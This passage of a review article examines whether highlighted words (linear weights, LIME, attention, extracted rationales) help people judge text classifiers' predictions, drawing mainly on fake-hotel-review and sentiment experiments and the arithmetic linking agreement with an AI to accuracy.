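# Highlighted words as decision aids in text classification and question answering

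## How words are highlighted and how the experiments work

A text classifier is a program that sorts text under a fixed set of labels, such as spam and not spam, positive and negative, or genuine and deceptive. Many classifiers come with a display that highlights, or colours, the words that most influenced the label. Designers offer these highlights to people who make the final decision, such as a moderator deciding whether a hotel review is fake, in the hope that seeing the grounds for a prediction will help them judge when to accept it.

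Researchers disagree about whether highlights help people make decisions. Some think highlights point readers to patterns in the text that they would otherwise miss. Others think highlights mostly persuade, because a prediction with coloured words beside it looks better founded and people accept it more often, right or wrong. A third group thinks highlights help when they lead to evidence the reader can check, as when a question-answering system marks the sentence that contains its answer. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used classifiers that newer language models have overtaken. The conclusions each experiment can support depend on how the highlights were produced and what the researchers measured.

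### The weights of a linear model

The simplest classifiers give each word in their vocabulary a number, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights so that the classifier reproduces the known labels of the training texts as well as possible. To classify a new text, the classifier adds up the weights of its words, ignoring their order. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) used such a classifier, a linear support vector machine, on 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half the reviews came from TripAdvisor and half from crowd-workers who had only imagined their stay.

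In an invented example, a hotel review contains four words with nonzero weights: "Chicago" (+0.9), "my" (+0.6), "luxury" (+0.5) and "bathroom" (−0.8). Positive weights count toward "deceptive" and negative weights toward "genuine". The score is the sum of the weights, 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into a probability that the review is deceptive. A score of zero gives 50% and a score of 1.2 gives 77%, so the model predicts "deceptive" with 77% confidence.

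A feature attribution method gives each input word a score for its influence on one prediction. In a linear model, the weights are already these scores, so they don't need to be estimated. Removing "Chicago" lowers the total to 0.3 and the probability to 57%, while removing "bathroom" raises them to 2.0 and 88%.

Turning these numbers into colour requires deciding how many words to mark and whether to show which label each word supports. Suppose the display has room for two words. Unsigned highlighting uses the size of each weight but ignores its sign, so it marks "Chicago" and "bathroom" in the same colour, although "Chicago" is the strongest evidence for the label and "bathroom" is the only evidence against it. Signed highlighting uses a different colour for each label. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) uses red for deceptive and green for genuine, with darker shades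 for heavier weights, so "Chicago" would be red and "bathroom" green.

Lai and Tan deliberately used unsigned highlights because they wanted to test highlights without revealing the prediction, and colours reveal it. If the display marks all four words of the invented review, three in red and one in green, most readers will guess the label. An improvement from signed highlights may therefore come partly from the colours revealing the label.

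A signed highlight shows which label a word supports but not why. Lai and colleagues explain that "Chicago" points to deception because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name specific places. Readers who don't know this will find a red "Chicago" hard to interpret.

### LIME

In a neural network no fixed weight belongs to a word. "Good" counts one way after "very" and another way after "not". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method, LIME, that needs no access to the inside of the classifier at all. It works from the outputs:

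1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted. 
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy with most of its words missing counts for little. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original and σ sets how fast the weight drops.
4. Fit a small linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word. The fit minimises the weighted squared error and may use at most K words.

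LIME uses the coefficients of the small model as attributions. They can be positive or negative, so the highlights are signed. On the invented review, a copy that keeps only "Chicago" and "bathroom" scores 0.1, a probability of 52%, while a copy that keeps only "my" and "luxury" scores 1.1, a probability of 75%. Fitting the small model to enough such copies would give "Chicago" a positive coefficient and "bathroom" a negative one, without using the classifier's weights.

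The result approximates the classifier near one text. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to that text, no faithful linear summary may exist. The original paper first selects the K words with one regression technique and then fits their coefficients with another, whereas the default software, which *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes, uses weighted ridge regression, a linear fit that keeps the coefficients small. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same text can highlight different words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions this instability but still describes LIME as popular, since it works with any model and runs fast.

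The original argument for highlighting words used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who sees this can tell that the classifier will fail elsewhere. In most experiments on decision aids, participants must instead judge a single case, which is harder than judging the whole model.

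### Attention weights

Many neural networks for text contain a component called attention, which gives each word a weight. These weights are easy to show as a heatmap, with darker shading for larger weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes the standard form. The network first converts each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. A scoring function then compares each list with a query, such as a representation of the question the system has to answer. The network rescales the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and computes its prediction from the weighted average of the lists.

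BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has many sets of attention weights, so researchers must choose which to use for highlighting. Lai and colleagues averaged the twelve sets that belong to the first position in the final layer and highlighted the ten words with the highest averages. Attention weights are never negative, so the highlights are always unsigned. An attention map of the invented review might give "Chicago" 0.40 and "bathroom" 0.35, and both words would appear in the same colour. Researchers disagree about whether the weights reflect what drove the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that they largely do not, and a reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation", summarised in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), challenged their assumptions.

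### Extracted rationales

LIME and attention maps both start from a trained classifier that takes the whole text as input. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) changes the classifier itself. A generator selects some of the words, called the rationale, and an encoder predicts the label from those words alone.

The two parts train together on a single loss with three terms. The first is the prediction error. The second grows with the number of selected words, which keeps the rationale short. The third grows with the number of places where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. The training data doesn't mark which words make a good rationale. In the paper's example, a beer review gives five stars for look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Later versions often set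 a target share of words in advance, as *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes. According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the original system did about as well as one given the full text, while using no more than 30% of the words in most cases.

Words outside such a rationale cannot have reached the encoder, a guarantee that attention maps lack. The guarantee is limited, because the generator received the full text and the rationale doesn't show why it picked those words or which label each one favours. Still, readers can judge a phrase more easily than ten separate words, which matters for the view that highlights help when people can check them.

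### What the participants see

The experiments put people in front of a series of texts and vary what appears alongside. Lai and Tan set much of the pattern. Each of their crowd-workers went through three training examples, judged 20 reviews as genuine or deceptive, and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Each worker saw only one kind of display, with 80 workers for each. Across this literature the usual conditions are:

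- the text alone, which measures what people can do unaided;
- the text with highlights but no predicted label;
- the text with the predicted label alone;
- the text with the predicted label and highlights;
- the text with the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it, such as the 77% of the invented review.

Experiments can isolate the effect of highlights on people who receive AI advice by comparing people who see the AI's label with highlights to people who see the label alone. Both groups get the same advice about the same texts, so only the highlighting differs. If the comparison group saw only the text, the label's effect would be mistakenly attributed to the highlights. Comparing highlights without a label to the text alone tests whether the highlights provide usable information by themselves, although few real systems hide their answer.

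Two refinements make the test stricter. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed their baseline group both the label and the confidence, then tested the effect of adding highlights. Confidence is easy to compute and already gives people some indication of when to doubt the label, so highlights should offer something beyond it. Lai and Tan added a group that saw randomly chosen words highlighted. If random highlights influence people as much as real ones, the choice of words has contributed nothing.

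The researchers also decide how often the AI is wrong, which readers of these papers can easily miss. Bansal and colleagues picked texts on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, which leaves room for each to correct the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a classifier that was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they drew a sample on which it was right exactly half the time and did not tell participants how accurate it was. On such a sample, always agreeing with the AI is no better than guessing. But when the AI is right 87% of the time and people are close to chance, always agreeing is an excellent strategy, so anything that encourages agreement will appear to improve people's decisions.

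### What the researchers count

Accuracy is the share of a person's final decisions that are correct. Agreement is the share that match the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right; Lai and Tan call it "trust". Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Complementary performance, the most demanding standard, requires a person with AI help to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% accuracy with help from an AI that scores 87% has improved a great deal but doesn't meet this standard, because the AI alone is more accurate.

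None of these measures records what the person would have answered without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for two answers to each text, one before the advice and one after it, and compute a pair of ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the correct answer.
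- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the correct answer.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Highlights that merely persuade should raise RAIR and lower RSR, while informative ones should raise at least one score without lowering the other.

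A hypothetical example shows how the measures can give different results for the same participant. She judges 16 reviews, and the AI is right on eight of them. Before seeing its advice, she answers correctly on four of the reviews the AI gets right and four of the reviews it gets wrong. After seeing the advice, she changes two answers, one to a correct answer and one to a wrong one.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
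|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct final answers, out of 16 | 8/16 = 50% |
| Agreement | final answers that match the AI, out of 16 | 10/16 = 62.5% |
| Overreliance | final answers that match the AI, out of the 8 it got wrong | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Underreliance | final answers that differ from the AI, out of the 8 it got right | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| RAIR | switches to correct advice, out of 4 chances | 1/4 = 25% |
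| RSR | correct first answers kept against wrong advice, out of 4 chances | 3/4 = 75% |

Her first answers were also 50% correct, and they matched the AI's 50% of the time. So the advice raised her agreement with the AI by 12.5 points but did not change her accuracy. In four of the five cases counted as overreliance, she had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or agreed with it by coincidence. On their narrower definition, her overreliance is one in four. Two papers can therefore report very different rates for identical behaviour. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the broad definition and ten used the paired measures.

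The paired measures also have drawbacks. They use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, often a small part of the data. They also require people to answer before they see any advice, which probably makes them read more carefully, and perhaps makes them more stubborn, than people who see the text, label and highlights all at once. Even so, most recent studies use a design with two or more steps, including 20 of the 22 in the same review. Four of the 22 used a single step, and some used both designs. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applies the same two ratios to genuine and deceptive reviews, with LIME highlights as one of its conditions. A simpler safeguard is to report results separately for the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does for explanations written in sentences.

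### Guessing the model and rating one's trust

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted 97 user studies of explanations by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability, or the joint performance of person and AI. Only about a fifth measured joint performance.

A common way to test understanding is to have people guess the model's output from the explanation. Signed highlights should make that easy. A reader who sees "Chicago", "my" and "luxury" in red will guess "deceptive" and be right about the model, even if a real guest wrote the review. But a decision aid has to help people notice when the classifier is wrong, and someone can predict the classifier well and still miss its mistakes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn about this problem in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, and Bansal and colleagues give the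 same concern as a reason to measure the accuracy of final decisions directly.

Ratings of trust have a different weakness, which is that they measure an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. The two do go together to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Self-reported reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Following advice is also only a measure of agreement, which can rise without a change in accuracy.

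## The case that highlights inform readers: experiments on fake hotel reviews

Highlights can help most on tasks that a classifier does well and people do badly. Lai and Tan chose fake hotel reviews for this reason. People distinguish genuine reviews from invented ones at about chance level, while a simple linear model gets nearly nine in ten right, so the text must contain patterns that readers overlook. Highlights could show readers where those patterns are, and readers could take them into account while still making their own decisions.

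Lai and Tan care as much about keeping the decision with the person as they do about accuracy. They don't want governments to block texts automatically, and they cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges must know the limitations of a computed risk score and may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison. They therefore place their displays on a scale that runs from showing people only the text to letting the machine decide alone. An ideal display would improve decisions while revealing as little as possible of the model's answer. By that standard, highlights without a label are better than a label, provided they improve decisions.

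### Emulating people and discovering patterns

Lai and colleagues explain why highlights might help with some tasks and not others by distinguishing two ways of using a model. In an emulating task, people supply the correct answers and the model learns to reproduce them, as when crowd-workers write down what they see in photographs. A model that scores higher than people on such a task has usually learned the quirks of the dataset. People need little help except with the volume of work, and explanations are mainly useful to developers looking for faults in the model before they automate the job.

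In a discovering task, the correct answers come from events, such as whether a defendant released on bail commits a crime or whether a reviewer stayed at the hotel. The label can be right even if nobody could have worked it out from the text. A model trained on such labels may find patterns that people have never noticed, and may outperform people. The two kinds of task are ends of a continuum, since a novice can still learn from a model that only imitates experts.

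This distinction explains why the informing view needs discovering tasks like fake reviews, but people can't easily check highlights in these tasks because they don't know the pattern. They can check them in an emulating task, because anyone can see that "disappointed" counts against a product. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) offers some evidence of this difference. Crowd-workers judged whether single phrases supported one label or the other, and their agreement was 0.36 for clothing reviews and 0.12 for spam messages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers left hotel reviews out of this test because they thought people's judgements of them could not be trusted.

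Interviews by Lai and colleagues with 16 engineering graduate students suggest the same thing. All 12 who learned from highlighted examples were confused about why particular words pointed to "deceptive" or "genuine", and they made up reasons to help them remember. Seven of the 12 just memorised words or matched patterns. This could still count as informing the reader, because a memorised word can improve a decision about a new review. But it tells the reader less than the view suggests, and gives little basis for deciding when the pattern does not apply.

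### The hotel reviews

Myle Ott and colleagues published the 1,600 Chicago reviews in 2011 and 2013. Each of the 20 hotels has 40 genuine reviews and 40 invented ones. Half of each group are favourable and half unfavourable, so a review's tone does not show whether it is genuine. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the invented reviews knowing only the hotel's name and website.

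The differences between genuine and invented reviews make sense once someone points them out. Genuine reviews use concrete terms and are more specific about space, with words such as "small", "bathroom" and "location". Invented reviews say more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and contain more verbs, more superlatives and stronger emotion. The differences are stable within the dataset. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) trained ten classifiers on different parts of it and found 30 words that were strongly predictive in all ten, 16 of genuine reviews and 14 of deceptive ones. The study then examined whether large language models could turn such words into patterns that people understand, which readers must do for themselves when they see only highlights.

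The dataset has several limits. All the hotels are in Chicago, so the strongest clue to a fake, a mention of the city's name, depends partly on Ott and colleagues' choice of city. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, a mention of Chicago would be a specific comparison. The 2025 study adds 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. The fakes were also written by people with no stake in the hotel. Lai and Tan concede that if a real fraudster copied a genuine review word for word, no reader or model could detect it from the text. Half of the reviews are fake, which is convenient for scoring, but the proportion may be different on a real site.

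The fake hotel reviews in these experiments are also all human-written. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) tested people and language models on product reviews in which AI had written the fakes, and neither could reliably pick them out. Highlights can inform readers only if the model has found patterns that distinguish fake reviews from real ones.

### Nine displays compared

Lai and Tan held back 320 of the reviews from training and used them for the experiment. Five workers judged each review under each display, for a total of 1,600 judgements per display. Workers earned 5 cents per review and 2 cents more for each correct answer. The classifier was right on 87% of the same reviews.

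Three of the displays gave help without a predicted label. One marked the ten most heavily weighted words in a single colour. Another, the heatmap, marked the same words in shades of blue, with darker shades for heavier weights. The third showed two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive. The other displays gave the predicted label, alone or with other information.

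| What the workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and two similar reviews | no significant gain |
| Review and highlights (one colour or heatmap) | slightly above 51.1%, a significant gain |
| Review and predicted label | 61.9% |
| Review, label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Review, label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
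| The model alone | 87% |

The ninth display combined the label with a heatmap of randomly chosen words.

The small gain from highlights without a label is this experiment's clearest evidence that highlights inform readers. The highlights did not show which label each word supported, so they could not reveal the prediction, and workers who did better must have learned something from the words themselves. Lai and Tan traced the gain to the three training reviews at the start, which workers saw highlighted in the same way before learning the correct answers. One of these reviews was deceptive and had many highlighted instances of "my", and a participant reported looking for reviews with the most "my" and "I" from then on. Lai and Tan suspect that the gain might have disappeared without the training reviews. If they are right, workers learned a pattern from the highlights only because they had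 also seen which label it went with.

The effect is larger when workers also see the model's label. Adding the heatmap then raised accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%, and the highlighting must account for the 10.6 points. This gain does not show that workers learned anything about the reviews from the highlighting, because a statement that the model is 87% accurate raised accuracy by 12.7 points, and that statement is the same for every review. It cannot help people tell one review from another, but it can help them decide how far to follow the label in general, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests in a re-analysis.

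Lai and Tan also tested false statements about the model's accuracy, and the results weaken the case that information explains the 10.6 points. Workers who read that the model was only 50% accurate still did significantly better than workers who read nothing about its accuracy, although a 50% accurate model is useless for this task. When the statement also explained that the model would be correct 5 times out of 10, accuracy dropped by about 7 points and most of the advantage disappeared. Many workers had apparently responded to the presence of a number and paid little attention to its value. Coloured words might encourage people to follow a label in the same way.

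Workers who saw the model's label with randomly shaded words agreed with the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than workers who saw the label alone. With the real heatmap, agreement was 78.7%. A later re-analysis, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), found that random heatmaps also improved the accuracy of decisions. So part of a heatmap's effect does not depend on which words it marks. Lai and Tan take the remaining 5.3 points as a sign that people found valuable information in the real weights. But the real heatmap may instead have been more persuasive because shading "bathroom" and "luxury" looks more sensible than shading arbitrary words.

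If the real heatmap informed people, they should have agreed with the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They did so in all five displays that included a label, but the difference was statistically significant only for the label with stated accuracy and, oddly, the label with the random heatmap. It was not significant for the real heatmap. This is a weak test, since the model was wrong on only 13% of reviews, or about 200 judgements per display. Still, it does not support the informing view where support would have mattered most. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, re-analysed the same data and concluded that people both relied too little on the model and had trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

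### Signed highlights after a tutorial

Lai and colleagues suspected that the 2019 workers had been thrown in at the deep end. Their second experiment therefore gave everyone a tutorial first: a list of guidelines taken from earlier research on fake reviews, then ten example reviews with highlights and correct answers, then the guidelines again. The 480 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, next judged 20 new reviews each. They were divided equally among six displays:

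- the review alone;
- unsigned highlights, in shades of blue;
- signed highlights, in red and green;
- signed highlights and the predicted label;
- signed highlights, the label and access to the guidelines;
- signed highlights, the label, the guidelines and a statement that the model is about 86% accurate.

With the review alone, participants answered correctly about 60% of the time. Unsigned highlights made no significant difference (p = 0.67). Signed highlights raised accuracy to about 70%, significantly higher than with the review alone or with unsigned highlights. None of the three displays that added the label did significantly better than signed highlights alone.

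Lai and colleagues find this result hopeful. In the 2019 experiment, people improved greatly only when they were shown the predicted label. After a tutorial, participants in the later experiment did about as well with coloured words and no label, which appeared to leave more of the decision to them. Lai and colleagues note that the comparison is loose because the two experiments recruited and assigned people separately.

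Lai and colleagues also counted how many participants did better than the model on the same 20 reviews. Of the 320 people who saw signed highlights, 26 (8.1%) did. In their first experiment, where participants had no help while judging the reviews, only 2 of 480 did. The researchers see this as some reason to hope that people and AI together could outperform AI alone.

Three-quarters of the 320 also saw the predicted label, so the count cannot be credited to the highlights. A participant can also beat the model on 20 reviews by luck. The model is wrong on about 14% of reviews, so a participant who copies its answer on 19 reviews and overrides it on one, chosen at random, has about a 14% chance of finishing one point ahead. A group with many such participants would produce several winners. In the first experiment nobody could have won this way, because nobody knew the model's answers. A better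 test would be whether the average participant with highlights beats the model, and the average participant's accuracy was about 70%, far below the model's 86%.

### Counting the colours

A reader can benefit from signed highlights without understanding the words. The highlights show the ten heaviest weights in a review, which make up much of the sum that produced the model's label. A reader can therefore usually work out the label, which the researchers withheld, by comparing the amount of red with the amount of green. In one of the tutorial reviews, seven words are red, including "Chicago", "my" and "will", three are green, and the model predicted "deceptive".

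Readers who only count the red and green words can get the label wrong. Suppose a review has three pale red words with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and two dark green ones with weights of −1.2 and −1.0. There are more red words, but the weights add up to −1.0, so the model predicts "genuine". A reader who notices how dark the green is will still get the label right.

If people use the colours this way, signed highlights give them the model's prediction in another form. The rise from 60% to 70% would then show only that people do better when they have a good model's answer, which is not in dispute. The claim that highlights leave the decision to the person would also be weaker, since following a colour that stands for a label differs little from following the label. Lai and Tan left the signs out in 2019 to avoid this problem. Lai and colleagues later treated signed highlights as a milder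 form of help than the label.

Some people judge reviews by comparing how many words are highlighted in each colour. In the 2022 study of pattern-based classifiers, 100 crowd-workers judged ten hotel reviews, went through a tutorial, and judged the same ten again without help. They then judged them a third time with signed highlights and a list of the evidence for each side, but no label. Average scores were 5.5 out of 10 before the tutorial, 5.5 after it, and 6.6 with the highlights. When asked how they recognised a deceptive review, one participant who scored eight answered, "If it has more red than green." The researchers found this method surprisingly effective, probably because the model was good. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) showed people evidence for both labels in two colours, and many of the participants' comments were about how easy it had become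 to see the number of key words of each type.

Other participants in the 2022 study had learned something about the reviews. One was more inclined to believe a reviewer who wrote "location" instead of naming the city, or who mentioned elevators and doormen. Another looked for "my" and "I" close together. These comments show that both habits exist, and the same person may well use both. But the researchers selected the comments by hand from people who had scored eight or more, so they don't show how common either habit was.

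The accuracy figures from the 2020 experiment don't show whether the highlights informed readers or just revealed the model's label. Adding the label brought no significant gain, which could mean either that the colours had already revealed it or that readers understood the patterns and didn't need it. The failure of unsigned highlights is harder for the informing view to explain, because they also marked important words and the participants had just completed a tutorial on what such words mean. A defender could reply that people forget. Several of the students whom Lai and colleagues interviewed said that there were too many guidelines to remember, and someone who has forgotten whether "floor" suggests a genuine or a fake review will find a green "floor" more useful than a blue one.

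Participants may have been reading the model's prediction from the colours even though they reached only 70% accuracy. Counting the colours perfectly would have brought them close to the model's 86%, but people often disregard predictions even when they see them stated in words. In the 2019 experiment, the predicted label was right 87% of the time, but workers who saw it without further comment reached 61.9%.

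In the 2020 experiment, participants agreed with the model significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This could reflect understanding, but the colours alone could also produce it, because the model's mistakes tend to be close calls. The 2022 study gives figures for its own classifier on the same dataset. When that classifier correctly predicted "deceptive", it had found on average 12.1 patterns pointing to "deceptive" and 7.5 pointing to "genuine". When it wrongly predicted "deceptive", the averages were 9.5 and 8.3. Someone who only counted colours would see a clear majority in the first case and a near tie in the second, and would hesitate more over the wrong predictions without reading the reviews. Signed highlights therefore convey a rough measure of the model's confidence along with its label.

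To separate the two readings, researchers would need displays that give away the same label and the same confidence but differ in what the words can teach. After an identical tutorial, they could compare:

- signed highlights on the words the model actually used;
- the same number of red and green marks, in the same shades, on randomly chosen words;
- the predicted label with the model's confidence and no highlights;
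- the five strongest words for each label, all in equally dark colours, so that every review has five red and five green.

If people do as well with misplaced colours as with real ones, they are inferring the prediction from the colours. If they do better with the real ones, the choice of words matters, although this may only be because sensible-looking highlights are more persuasive. Separate results for the reviews the model got wrong would help tell persuasion from useful information, because more persuasive highlights should lower accuracy on those reviews and useful information should not. The balanced display is the most direct test. Its colours are always even, so counting them doesn't help, and any improvement over the review alone would have to come from the words. A final round of new reviews without highlights would show whether people had learned anything lasting.

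The 2020 experiment included none of these comparisons. It had no group that saw the label without highlights, so we can't tell whether signed highlights worked better than the prediction alone. The 2019 random heatmap is the closest match to the second display, but it was unsigned and appeared with the label.

### Later experiments on the same reviews

Later results from other researchers using the hotel reviews are less encouraging than the first ones. In *Can You Distinguish Truthful from Fake Reviews?*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2021) built a tool around BERT that shows a label, a probability and highlights drawn from attention weights. Their 24 participants judged ten reviews without the tool and then the same ten with it. Accuracy rose from 41% to 54%, while the model was right on seven of the ten. The tool showed the label, probability and highlights together, so the gain could have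 come from any of them. On a scale from 1 (no influence) to 5 (major influence), participants rated the probability 3.91, the label 3.69 and the highlights 1.87. Such ratings are an imperfect guide to what people used, but the low rating for highlights is plausible because attention weights are unsigned and in this case often fell on nouns such as "Chicago" and "morning".

Reingold and colleagues compared showing the label alone with showing the label and highlights, which is the most important comparison for a decision aid. They also tested a display with highlights from a second model that disagreed with the first. All 178 participants received the guidelines from the 2020 tutorial. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the displays.

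The reviews in this experiment were unusually hard. Reingold and colleagues drew them from the 10% of test reviews on which their two models disagreed, and the main model was wrong on 8 of the 20 that participants saw. They suggest that this is why its highlights gave little help. In 2019 the model had been right on 87% of the reviews, and the same kind of addition had raised accuracy by more than ten points. This contrast is some evidence against the view that highlights inform readers. If they do, they should help on hard reviews too, unless the model's patterns are misleading there, whereas highlights that mainly encourage agreement with the model will help only where it is usually right. However, the participants already had the guidelines, so they may also have had less left to learn from the highlights.

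He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to judge 20 reviews twice, first alone and then with a BERT prediction and LIME highlights on ten words. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews, and the participants' final accuracy was 64%. Every group saw highlights because the experiment tested a form of training, so the results can't show what the highlights added, only how well people with highlights and guidelines told good advice from bad. Before their training, participants in the trained groups gave up a wrong answer for correct advice 38% of the time (a RAIR of 38%) and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice almost as often, 36% of the time (an RSR of 64%).

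## The case that highlights persuade: sentiment experiments and the arithmetic of agreement

Highlights could have raised readers' accuracy on the fake hotel reviews without teaching them anything, because the classifier was so accurate that agreeing with it more often would have been enough. Researchers who think highlights mainly persuade believe this increased agreement explains most of the early gains.

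Bansal and colleagues based the argument on eight earlier results in which an AI explained its predictions, on tasks that included detecting fake reviews and predicting loan defaults and low blood oxygen during surgery. In every case, the AI alone did better than the person with AI help. In a study of income prediction, for example, people were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with help, while the AI was right 75% of the time. A rise in accuracy on such tasks doesn't show that explanations helped people judge the predictions.

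*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) argues that even accurate explanations can work as rhetoric and give a biased model unearned authority. It cites evidence of a halo effect, in which people who see a good explanation assume that the model is equally good. Bansal and colleagues cite older psychology research showing that people tend to agree with someone who offers an explanation, even a wrong one. They also suggest that if a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees the praise highlighted under the label "positive" may stop there and miss the complaint.

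### How agreement becomes accuracy

When there are only two possible answers, a person who agrees with the AI is right whenever the AI is right, and a person who disagrees is right whenever the AI is wrong. Accuracy therefore depends on three numbers:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Overall agreement is p × a + (1 − p) × b, where p is the AI's accuracy, a is how often the person agrees when the AI is right, and b is how often the person agrees when it is wrong. For a person who could always tell good advice from bad, a would be 1 and b would be 0.

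If someone ignores the text and follows the AI on a random share t of the cases, a and b both equal t, and accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × t. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, this is 0.13 + 0.74t, so each extra percentage point of agreement adds about three-quarters of a point of accuracy. With an AI that is right half the time, accuracy stays at 50% however often the person agrees.

The formula makes it possible to work out a and b from published averages. Subtracting accuracy from agreement leaves (1 − p) × (2b − 1). When Lai and Tan showed the label with a heatmap, agreement was 78.7% and accuracy 72.5%, so:

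- 0.787 − 0.725 = 0.062 = 0.13 × (2b − 1), which gives a b of about 74%;
- (0.787 − 0.13 × 0.74) / 0.87 gives an a of about 79%.

On this calculation, people followed the label 79% of the time when it was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong. This small gap fits Lai and Tan's finding that the difference was not statistically significant. If people had followed the label on a random 78.7% of the reviews, they would have been right 71.2% of the time. Choosing when to follow it therefore added about 1.3 percentage points to their accuracy.

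The results with the random heatmap fit the same explanation. People who saw it agreed with the model 73.4% of the time, which would produce an accuracy of 67.3% even if they chose at random when to agree. Accuracy with the label alone was 61.9%, so shading arbitrary words could account for about half of the 10.6 points that the real heatmap added.

These figures describe how people behaved with highlights. Measuring how much the highlights changed a and b separately would require the same calculation for the label alone. Still, the figures show that people could reach 72.5% with very little ability to spot the model's mistakes. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, reported a similar pattern when they compared predictions with and without explanations. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy.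 People had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but explanations did not significantly change it.

### What persuasion alone would do

Suppose highlights persuade people to give up a fixed share s of their disagreements with the AI, whether or not the AI is right. If they gave up all of them, their accuracy would equal the AI's. If they give up a share s, their accuracy moves that share of the way towards it:

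new accuracy = old accuracy + s × (p − old accuracy)

Lai and Tan's participants were 25.1 percentage points less accurate than the model when they saw only its predicted label. Adding the heatmap raised their accuracy by 10.6 points. Persuading them to give up 42% of their disagreements with the model would have produced that entire gain.

Persuading people to agree with the AI does not change their accuracy on average if they are as accurate as the AI, and it makes them less accurate if people who see the AI's label already outperform it. Information about the AI's mistakes would still help in both cases. An experiment can therefore distinguish persuading from informing much better when the AI is no more accurate than its users.

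### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks. After screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task. Two of the tasks used highlights. In these, participants decided whether reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and Amazon book reviews in the other.

The classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model based on BERT, and LIME supplied the highlights. In pilot studies, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The researchers then picked 50 unambiguous reviews for each task so that the AI was right on 42 of them, or 84%. Participants judged all 50 and learned after each one whether they were right. They earned 5 cents for every correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%, so nobody could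 win the bonus just by copying the AI.

One group worked alone and another saw the predicted label with the AI's confidence. The remaining groups also saw one of four kinds of highlights:

- highlights for one label, which marked only the words that favoured the AI's prediction;
- highlights for both labels, which marked the words for each in a different colour;
- adaptive highlights, which covered one label when the AI was confident and both when it was not;
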